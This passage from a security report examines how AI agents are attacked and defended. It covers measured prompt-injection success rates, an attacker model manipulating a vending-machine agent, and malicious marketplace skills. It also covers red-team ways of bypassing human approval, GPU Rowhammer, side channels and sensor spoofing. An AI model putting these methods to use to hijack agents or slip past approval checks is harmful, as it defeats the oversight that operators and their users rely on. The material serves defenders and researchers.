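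A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. These runs used Anthropic's general misuse filters but no filters designed for prompt injection. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Two days later, OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, tested with safeguards on against 1,810 attacks from the same competitions. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. Because the safeguards differed, the 1.0% and 8.5% figures are only roughly comparable.

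Persistent attackers succeed much more often. For coding tasks, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the new ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 with and without filters for injected text. The browser test used attacks that people had developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7, and its safeguards also included a check on outgoing actions.

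| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
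| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic calls the coding tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact target and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair, but it may not protect a company whose agent is easy to copy, since an attacker can practise on the copy. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that manages a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, refined its attacks on a simulation of the agent before using them on the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order an item worth over $100 and offer it also for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

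The coding results also suggest that safeguards can interfere with each other, because Anthropic's filter for cyber misuse sent many of the attacks to a model that was less able to resist them. When the filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those may have been easier cases, since the filter diverts the requests that look most like hacking.

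Scores for the same model can therefore vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports a success rate of 0.56% for the original coding attacker when no injection filters were used. In September the figure was 2.68%, in a test that included answers from the older model. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40 scenarios.

### What a small rate means after many attempts

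If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The arithmetic supports this, since an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of getting in at least once.

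Real attempts are rarely independent, and measured success rates often fall well below the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack. If attempts were independent, that would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 on a desktop, the single-attempt rate was 17.8%, which implies near certainty by the 200th attempt under the formula, but VentureBeat reported 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

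This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. In an extreme case, one agent in 100 obeys every injection and the other 99 obey none. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who emails thousands of companies targets a different agent each time. With 100 attempts on different agents, chosen at random from a very large population of this kind, the chance of success goes back up to 63%.

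The formula can also underestimate the defender's risk. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts. A text that hijacks one copy of an agent may also hijack all the others. In that case the average number of victims is the same as with independent agents, but they are hijacked together. Detection helps the defender, provided someone blocks the attacker after the first few failures.

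No attack succeeded in the 110 browser scenarios with all safeguards on. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true share of scenarios where an attack can succeed could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Testing each scenario ten times does little to narrow that range, because the repeated attempts reuse the same scenario.

### Filters, training and separation

An input filter examines text for signs of an injection before the agent acts on it. In the coding tests, Anthropic's filters cut the share of successful attempts by a little over three quarters against both attackers. But the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Filters like these are valuable against an attacker who gets only a few tries, but much less so against one who can keep trying unnoticed.

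Wang and colleagues based their detector on the observation that the recipe model's internal activity reflected the forbidden request even as the model answered it. They fed models about 30 pairs of permitted and forbidden requests and compared the patterns of internal activity. The average difference gave a direction that corresponds to a breach of the agent's rules. The detector measures how far each new input points in that direction and raises an alarm above a set threshold. It missed fewer than 1% of attacks and took 0.11 seconds per query.

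The detector needs access to the model's internal activity, so a waterworks that rents its model could not install it. It also looks for requests outside an agent's stated purpose, so it could miss a request for a slightly lower chlorine dose, which is well within a dosing agent's purpose. The miss rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a detector that flagged every input would miss nothing. Each false alarm delays or blocks legitimate work, and operators who see too many may begin to ignore real alarms.

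Developers can train the model itself to resist attacks. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could earn its reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios outside its training, compared with 13% for human testers.

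OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. A type of direct injection that had worked on GPT-5.1 over 95% of the time worked on GPT-5.6 less than 10% of the time, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against GPT-Red. Against the indirect attacks that people had devised for Gray Swan's competitions, its failure rate within 15 attempts was 27.0%. The drop to 8.5% for Astra, which had more training of the same kind, suggests that the method partly carries over to unfamiliar attackers.

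Filters and training make the model less likely to obey hostile text. Developers can also assume that it sometimes will, and design the surrounding software so that the text cannot determine the agent's actions. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS mentions, does this with information-flow control. In systems of this type, each piece of data carries a label for its source through every later step. Before the agent takes a sensitive action, conventional code checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted material could have influenced the choice. The check gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeatedly rewording the text.

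At the waterworks, the agent would fix its plan from the operator's task before opening the supplier's data sheet. A separate model with no tools could then read the sheet and return the product's concentration as a single number. The harness would accept only a number in that position, much like the database's reserved slot, so it would not pass on a sentence in the sheet that demanded a lower dose.

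An agent with a fixed plan is less flexible. It cannot carry out a request such as "read the supplier's email and do what it asks", because the untrusted text is supposed to determine the action. The harness can refuse such requests or ask a person to approve each step, but either makes the agent much less useful. Computer-use agents are also hard to protect, because they learn where to click from the same screen that may contain the attack. Shahriar and colleagues found no defence that does well on robustness, coverage, overhead and scalability at once, and stronger protection consistently took more time and computing.

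A partial version lets the model plan but checks its actions before they run. In the browser test, the extra safeguard is a second program that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Together with the input filters, it reduced successful attempts from 2.64% to zero. However, people had written those attacks for an older model, so the result does not show how well the combination would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

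Even with strict separation, a document can contain false information. An attacker who controls the data sheet can change the stated concentration, and the agent would calculate a wrong dose from it without obeying any instruction. The waterworks could compare that figure with the label on the delivered drum, or reject any dose far from what the tank levels and recent readings imply. An attacker could still shift the dose within the permitted range, so the width of that range limits the harm.

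## Software: tools, credentials and third-party code

A language model produces only text, which has no effect on a file, a bank account or a pump until the harness turns part of it into a tool call. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe how the model returns a structured response containing a tool's name and the values it needs, which the harness extracts to run the tool. At the waterworks, the response might name the proposal tool and supply a dose of 0.8 milligrams per litre.

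The tool runs with the agent's permissions, no matter whose words led the model to choose it. What an attacker can do with a hostile sentence therefore depends on the tool. The proposal tool accepts one number and shows it to an operator. A shell, which runs any command it receives, would let the attacker use the same sentence to do nearly anything that the agent's account on the host computer can do.

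Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the harness to the kernel, the core part of an operating system, which grants or refuses each program's requests. A kernel can refuse a request even if someone has tricked the user. Many agents have no equivalent, because the code that is supposed to check the tools and memory runs with the same privileges as they do.

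### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its authority. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate this with a purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents begin to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

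The attacker doesn't need a password for the financial system, which correctly verifies that the agent may approve payments but doesn't check who wanted this one. The update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider was also a confused deputy. The remedy in that case is to check the insider's own permissions. This fails when the request comes from a compromised tool or a web page, because the software can identify only the agent's legitimate user. The owner then has to limit what the agent can do, for example by capping payments and accepting only known suppliers.

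### Permissions, keys and sandboxes

Giving an agent broad access is convenient for whoever installs it and causes no visible trouble until an attacker uses that access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs to read only those of the person asking.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. Red Hat's *MCP security* discusses a weakness in how agents use the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Red Hat attributes the weakness to poor separation of contexts and coarse permissions rather than a classic bug in the server's code, and recommends giving the agent access only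 to specific repositories. If an agent can read only a public repository, an attacker who hijacks it cannot make it leak private code.

Permissions can also be out of date. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a company adds a scheduling component to its customer-support agent and approves broad access once, at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on the saved approval, which lets the attacker manage customers' accounts and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the software checked permissions on every call, the company could withdraw the access as soon as it learned of the compromise. Until then, the checks would help only if they also examined whether each call fitted the current support ticket.

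A stolen key is worse than a hijacked agent in one respect, because the thief can use it from another computer, where none of the harness's filters and limits apply. In September 2026, vuln.today's *Model Context Protocol* listed a flaw in an MCP server for GitLab, a site for storing code. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could read its access token and take over the GitLab account. If several agents share one key, the owner can't tell from the logs which of them used it, and replacing the key interrupts them all. Keys that expire when a task ends give a thief less time to use them.

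*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping keys out of the agent's reach. A separate gateway holds them and carries out approved requests. An attacker who controls the agent can still misuse the gateway's services, but loses that access when the owner shuts the agent down.

A small mistake can defeat a sandbox. Red Hat describes a flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for files, which is supposed to confine an agent to chosen folders. The server checked only whether a requested file's path began with the path of a permitted folder, so an agent with access to "reports" could also reach a folder called "reports-private". Together with a related flaw, this let attackers run their own code on the host.

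### Ordinary flaws in agent software

Some attacks on agents bypass the model. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, with access to files, email and a shell. In January 2026, researchers at DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could steal the token that controls it. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that the page could then connect to the agent, switch off its safety controls and run commands. Copies that accepted connections only from their own computer were vulnerable too, because the user's browser runs on that computer. Filters and training against prompt injection would not have helped, because the attack did not require the model to read anything. OpenClaw's developers released a fix before the flaw became public on 3 February, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

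Another common flaw is command injection, in which a program inserts outside text into a command and part of that text runs as a command itself. In one example GitLab lists, OpenClaw's routine for renewing a login on Macs inserted the new token into a shell command. The fixed version passes the token as plain data.

Command injection accounts for most of the known flaws in MCP software. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) reports 99 MCP entries for 2025 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. According to *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, Arve Kjoelen, a former head of information security at McAfee, also found 99 and traced about 60% of them to command injection. For *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched the catalogue with keywords and a language model and found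 95, over 60% of which were injection flaws. A difference of four is unsurprising because analysts have to decide what counts as MCP software.

Girnus and colleagues also report that the yearly count of flaws in agent software overall rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. This increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous agents became, because more agent software exists and more people examine it. For example, the yearly count of AI-related flaws nearly tripled in 2021, mainly because Google audited its own TensorFlow library.

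Microsoft also cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* dates the audit to late January 2026 and says eight were critical. Such large totals may include many flaws that no attacker could use. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI identified were exploitable.

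### Code and descriptions from other people

An attacker can also get the owner to install a malicious skill. Skills are packages of written instructions, which may include programs, that OpenClaw users install to extend their agents. The instructions explain how to reach a goal, and the model decides during the task which tools to call. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can therefore lead to different actions in different contexts, so a reviewer who tests it once may miss the harmful one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that OpenClaw does not isolate a skill from the agent's own authority. A malicious skill can act through any account where the agent is logged in.

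Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. These are part of the model's context, so a malicious one can influence the model even if the model never calls that tool. An exaggerated description can also do harm, because models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Editing a description changes no program file, so a conventional malware scanner won't detect it. Microsoft recommends treating descriptions as code, which means reviewing them before installation and after every change.

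Attackers have long published malicious software packages under names that resemble those of legitimate ones, and an agent that fetches packages while it works may pick the wrong one with nobody watching. Public directories offer limited protection. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that its researchers planted a malicious test entry in nine of eleven MCP directories.

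Some model file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model in memory alongside its weights, and an attacker can use these instructions to run code as soon as someone loads the file. Girnus and colleagues consider this the main risk in machine-learning frameworks. An owner can prevent this attack by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers, though the weights themselves could still contain a backdoor.

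A component that was safe when installed can become harmful through an update. Microsoft therefore advises owners to pin the version of every third-party tool and monitor changes. But a pinned version also misses fixes. An owner who pinned OpenClaw in mid-January 2026 would have kept the flaw that exposed its token. Pinning is safe only if someone is responsible for testing new versions promptly.

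### From a marketplace listing to stolen passwords

The campaign that the security company Koi named ClawHavoc began on ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, by default, anyone could upload a skill there. The attackers published skills that claimed to track cryptocurrency wallets, summarise videos or keep other software up to date. Some had names that a user might enter by mistyping "clawhub".

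Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that the skill's documentation looked professional but told users to install a helper program first. Windows users received the helper in a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners could not open. Mac users had to copy a script from a website into their computer's command window. Both versions of the helper were malware that ran with the user's own rights. The Mac version collected saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys programmers use to log in to other machines. Removing the skill afterwards would not undo the theft, so a victim had to replace every password and key on the computer.

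The entry point was the supply chain under Liu and colleagues' rule, because the skills were malicious before anyone installed them. The attackers deceived people into running a program outside the agent, so they did not need to hijack a model, and a sandbox around the agent would have had no effect. It would have been more effective for the marketplace to review uploads and for employers to forbid installing unapproved programs.

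A few skills outside the main campaign worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which can hold its keys, to an outside address. A sandbox that hid the file and allowed connections only to a weather service could have prevented the theft. Two others contained working code for searching a betting market, but also a hidden backdoor that opened during an ordinary search. A reviewer who examined only the installation steps would have missed the backdoor.

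Microsoft reports 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace. The closest original count is Koi's. An OpenClaw agent and the researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from ClawHavoc. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

Other counts vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports 386, found by the researcher Paul McCarty. Bitdefender's figure, quoted by Unit 42, is about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, classified only 49 (2%) as likely malicious. The audits covered different samples and used different definitions. Many listings were also near copies of each other with random letters added to the name,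 so the totals are a poor guide to how many attackers there were or how many people they robbed.

### Testing agents as if they were operating systems

Pirch and colleagues tested whether four agents follow the principles that protect ordinary computers from their users and programs. The agents were OpenClaw; IronClaw, which its developers designed for security; Nanobot, whose core is under 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. All ran with recommended settings and the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B.

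The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent. In 11, the attacker was a person with permission to send the agent messages, in effect an insider. In the other 5, the attacker was the author of a skill. Each attack started from an identical copy of a virtual computer and counted as a success if it worked within three attempts. For events on the computer itself, such as writing to a protected file, the researchers relied on a monitor in the operating system's kernel rather than the agent's own account.

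The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent. Some attacks did not apply because the agent lacked the feature they targeted.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
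| Sandboxing of files, settings and keys | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed every test in that group, while the other three agents failed two of fifteen between them. But none of the four agents kept one user's information from another or refused to message a stranger on an attacker's behalf. A sandbox around the whole agent cannot separate users whose data are all inside it. The waterworks would have this problem if operators, technicians and contractors shared one agent.

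The totals do not rank the agents by risk. The test counts reading a public web address as a successful attack, although many owners want their agent to do this, and gives it the same weight as changing the agent's own code, which is far more serious.

The choice of model mattered more than Pirch and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models and concluded that the choice had a negligible effect on a substantial part of them. That holds for IronClaw, where GPT-5.5 reduced the number of successful attacks only from seven to six, but on OpenClaw the number fell from 16 to five. The researchers had not adapted their prompts to the new model, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed with more than five. Even so, a resistant model evidently makes up for some missing safeguards. Relying on one is a weak security plan, because an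 owner may switch to a cheaper model without realising that the old one was compensating for the lack of a sandbox.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

The useful way to compare safeguards is to assume that the attacker already controls the model's output.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Use of tools and data that the task does not need | Misuse of everything the task does need |
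| Checks on each action, outside the model | Actions that break a stated rule | Harmful actions, or combinations of actions, that satisfy every rule |
| Sandboxing | Access to the rest of the host computer | Misuse of the files, tools and connections inside the sandbox |
| Signed components | Installation of altered or unknown code | Everything, if the attacker hijacked the model through text |
| Human approval | Actions that the person rejects | Actions that need no approval, and any that the person accepts by mistake |

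Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. It works even when nobody recognises the attack, because an attacker cannot make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. The waterworks agent has no tool that writes to the PLC, so text alone cannot make it change the setpoint directly. It can still submit a bad proposal, because its task requires it to submit proposals.

Checks outside the model can restrict how an agent uses its tools, but a hijacked waterworks agent with a dose limit could still propose the lowest permitted value every hour. Zhao and colleagues are especially concerned about combinations of permitted actions. An agent allowed to read internal data and send reports to a customer can leak the data even if each action passes its own check. Their design therefore labels data by source, much as Microsoft's FIDES does, and blocks certain data from certain destinations.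 It also requires a trusted person or system to declare everything the task will need before the agent starts, and creates no connection to anything else. A careless declaration can reproduce the broad permissions it was supposed to replace.

Sandboxing is most useful for agents that write and run code, because nobody can list in advance every command they may need. It adds little protection when an agent's only dangerous tool is one the sandbox permits. For example, a perfect sandbox around the waterworks agent would still let its proposals reach the operator.

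A digital signature shows who published a component and that nobody has altered it since. It would have exposed a tampered copy of a known plugin. It doesn't show the publisher's intentions, so the ClawHavoc attackers could have signed their own skills. Signatures protect an owner who also accepts components only from a short list of publishers.

For most owners, it makes sense to remove unnecessary access first, then add checks and a sandbox around the remaining access, and require human approval only for actions that are still dangerous. If an owner starts with approval, people will have to judge many actions that the agent never needed to be able to take.

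### Approval fatigue

People who receive many harmless approval requests begin to accept them without reading. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tested deployed agents for twelve months and found that bypassing human approval worked most consistently. The team sometimes wore people down with requests, sometimes split a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review, and sometimes exploited agents that asked for approval only some of the time. Several attacks began with an outside message and led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone having to approve or click anything after the agent had started.

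Designers or operators can remedy the last problem by deciding which actions need approval and giving the agent no say, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises. Conventional code can then stop every such action until a person responds.

A hijacked model can produce a reassuring description of a dangerous action, so Microsoft recommends generating the description in an approval request from the tool call itself. The waterworks screen should show the current dose, the proposed dose and the tank levels straight from the database, with the model's explanation below them and clearly labelled as the model's. Microsoft also recommends splitting compound requests into separate actions and requiring stricter approval for those that are hard to reverse. A plant can require a second person to approve the most serious changes.

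The agent at the waterworks makes 24 proposals a day. If only three of them change the dose, the other 21 get the operator into the habit of pressing "accept". The harness could drop proposals that don't change the dose, which would give the operator time to examine the remaining three.

But this creates a gap, because a hijacked agent could do harm by proposing no change when the water needs more chlorine, and the operator would see no request. The waterworks would therefore need a low-chlorine alarm that measures the outgoing water directly and does not depend on the agent. The alarm would also help if the dose fell in steps too small to attract attention.

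## Hardware: chips, sensors, motors and physical access

An attacker can interfere with an agent's chips, sensors and motors without putting any text in the model's input. How hard this is depends mainly on how close the attacker has to get. The table starts with the easiest form of access, which may require only a rented account.

| Access the attacker needs | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
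| Code on a shared machine | Disturbing another program's memory | Control of the whole computer |
| Presence nearby | Playing a tone that shakes a drone's motion sensor | False readings |
| A few minutes at the machine | Fitting a small board between a memory module and its slot | Stolen keys |
| Possession of the device | Restoring an old record of how many wrong PINs someone has entered | Unlimited guesses |
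| A place in the supply chain | Copying a processor's secret keys before the buyer receives it | A compromised machine that looks genuine |

### Bit flips in a graphics processor

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every cell many times a second. If a program reads one row of cells repeatedly and fast enough, it can drain cells in nearby rows before their next refresh, and some of their bits flip. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. The program reads only its own data, which it is allowed to do, but the flipped bits may belong to another program.

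Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, has been known in ordinary main memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use it to flip bits on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they attacked on an Nvidia RTX A6000, but a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

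One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store a model's weights. A common 16-bit format represents a weight as

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

where $s$ gives the sign, $E$ is a five-bit exponent and $f$ holds the remaining digits. The top bit of $E$ is worth 16. In a weight between −1 and 1 that bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can swamp everything else the model calculates at that point.

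In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to corrupt a GPU's page table, which records where each program's data is in memory. Corrupting one entry let an ordinary program rewrite its own page table and so access all of the card's memory. The researchers used this access to steal another program's cryptographic keys. They also reduced a model's accuracy to zero by altering a single branch in the code that runs it, which a check of the model's weights would not have detected.

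They then moved from the GPU to the host computer and gained full control of it. The host had an active IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. The attack bypassed it by corrupting data that the GPU's driver trusts and allows the GPU to write.

Both attacks assumed that the owner had switched off error correction. Error correction stores extra check bits that let the card repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. If three or more bits flip, the card may make a wrong repair without reporting an error. Owners may leave error correction off because it can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that had it off by default.

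Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated it. The attack hammered the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection. The table compares the three attacks on the same model of card. All the flip counts come from tests without error correction.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Error correction during that result |
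|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Image models lose most of their accuracy | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Full control of the host | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Full control of the host | On |

With error correction on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the card until someone reset it. The researchers also found one triple flip that error correction missed, which gave them full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Double flips triggered an alarm, but the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. Finding usable flips took four days on the A6000, and the attack took less than two minutes after that.

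An attacker therefore needs to run programs on the card for days. Strangers can't do this on a GPU that runs only its company's own model, but they may be able to do it through an agent that writes or downloads code if the agent's sandbox includes the GPU. GPUThor flipped bits on all four workstation cards of one generation, the A4000 to A6000, but on none of the other cards tested, including the A10, L4 and RTX 4090. Those cards may have better protection or need a different attack pattern. The researchers worked only on their own cards and on virtual machines they controlled, so the results do not show that criminals use the technique.

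According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026 and now recommends combining error correction with an active IOMMU and monitoring cards for memory errors and unexpected resets. Nvidia expects a properly configured IOMMU to block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The one triple flip is evidence that an IOMMU limits the takeover rather than fully blocking it. Owners who cannot accept the remaining risk can keep other people's programs off the card.

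### Side channels

Rowhammer changes data. A side channel reveals it, through a by-product of the computation such as its timing or its radio emissions.

A language model outputs each token as a number, and ordinary software looks up the matching text in a table. Each lookup leaves a trace in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that detects these traces by timing its own use of the cache. The program groups similar traces, and a second language model, trained for the purpose, turns the sequence of groups back into text. The method recovered the meaning of what local models wrote, including one that served the agent OpenClaw.

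The spying program needs no special rights and could be hidden in an editor's plugin. It must share a processor core with the victim, and it first does trial runs by sending the model its own prompts. An owner can switch off core sharing, but this reduces the processor's performance by 25% to 35%. Most owners will lose less performance by keeping unknown programs off the agent's computer, which also protects against simpler theft.

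A customer who rents a computer is also exposed to attacks by its operator. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) acted as a malicious cloud operator whose customer used an encrypted virtual machine on Intel processors. They could not read the encrypted memory, but they reconstructed a prompt by observing which parts of memory the software accessed while converting the prompt into numbers. *OTRO* (2026) reports over 90% similarity between the original and reconstructed prompts. Protecting the GPU does not prevent this attack, because the conversion takes place on the main processor before the model runs.

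The remedy is a conversion program that accesses memory in the same pattern regardless of the text. Hornetz and colleagues built one for a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and found the delay acceptable. Until suppliers adopt such programs, an owner can at least keep passwords out of the agent's context.

Some side-channel attacks work without running any code on the target machine. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer often found in robots, and extracted the weights of a two-layer image network from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. That network is far smaller than a language model. They also detected emissions from an RTX 4090 running a language model, from 100 cm away and through glass, but they describe this longer-range work as exploratory. Detecting emissions at that distance does not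 show that billions of weights can be copied, though an attacker who already has the public version of a customised model may need only the small part that its owner changed.

### False readings from light, sound and radio

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage and then into a number. An attacker can fake the quantity or disturb the conversion. In both cases the software receives a properly formatted number from the right device. Encrypting or signing the reading doesn't help, because the reading is already false before either step.

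Light can blind a camera or add stripes and spots to its image. It can also make a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, report objects that aren't there. The lidar calculates distance as $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time until the reflection returns, so a false pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds before the real one makes a wall appear 10 metres closer. A flickering laser beam can make some microphones produce the same signal as a voice would.

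Sound can disrupt motion sensors. The gyroscope in a drone contains a tiny vibrating mass, and the drone measures its rotation by how far the mass moves sideways. A tone at the mass's natural frequency moves it in much the same way, so the drone corrects for a rotation that never happened. In 2015, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, made a drone crash by playing such a tone through a small speaker mounted on it. An attacker on the ground would need a much louder source and would have to keep it aimed at the moving drone.

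Even a tone far too fast for the drone to follow can produce a slow false movement. A sensor that takes $f_s$ readings a second records a tone of frequency $f$ as one of frequency

$$f_{\text{false}} = |f - n f_s|$$

where $n$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. At 1,000 readings a second, a tone of 5,001 hertz looks like a gentle rocking once a second. A filter that removes high frequencies before the sensor takes its readings prevents this. Software cannot reliably remove the rocking afterwards, because it looks like real movement.

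Radio waves can induce a voltage in the wire between a sensor and its controller. The waterworks' level sensors are vulnerable in principle if long, unshielded cables connect them to the PLC, although steady false values are much harder to produce than random noise. Shielded cable is cheap and would reduce this risk.

Satellite navigation is an easier target because the receiver depends on weak signals from about 20,000 kilometres away. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver works out an apparent distance $\rho_i$ to satellite $i$ from the signal's delay:

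$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,\delta$$

Here $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ is the receiver's own position and $\delta$ is the error of the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of $x$ and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. A spoofer transmits stronger copies of the signals with slightly different delays. Changing a delay by one microsecond changes the apparent distance by 300 metres.

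A careful satellite-navigation spoofer starts with the receiver's true position and shifts it slowly, so the receiver detects no jump. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin did this to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's consent. The crew saw the ship drifting off course on their screen and steered to correct it, which took the real ship off course. Unlike most attacks in this section, satellite spoofing is common in the field. Airline crews flying near war zones regularly report false positions.

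Europe's Galileo system now adds digital signatures to its free navigation messages, which makes forged messages detectable. A spoofer can still record genuine signals and replay them with a delay. A delivery robot can protect itself better by comparing its satellite position with its wheel rotations and camera images. Fixed plants that get their time from satellites are also vulnerable, since a false clock can put the records of an incident in the wrong order.

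### How a small error grows

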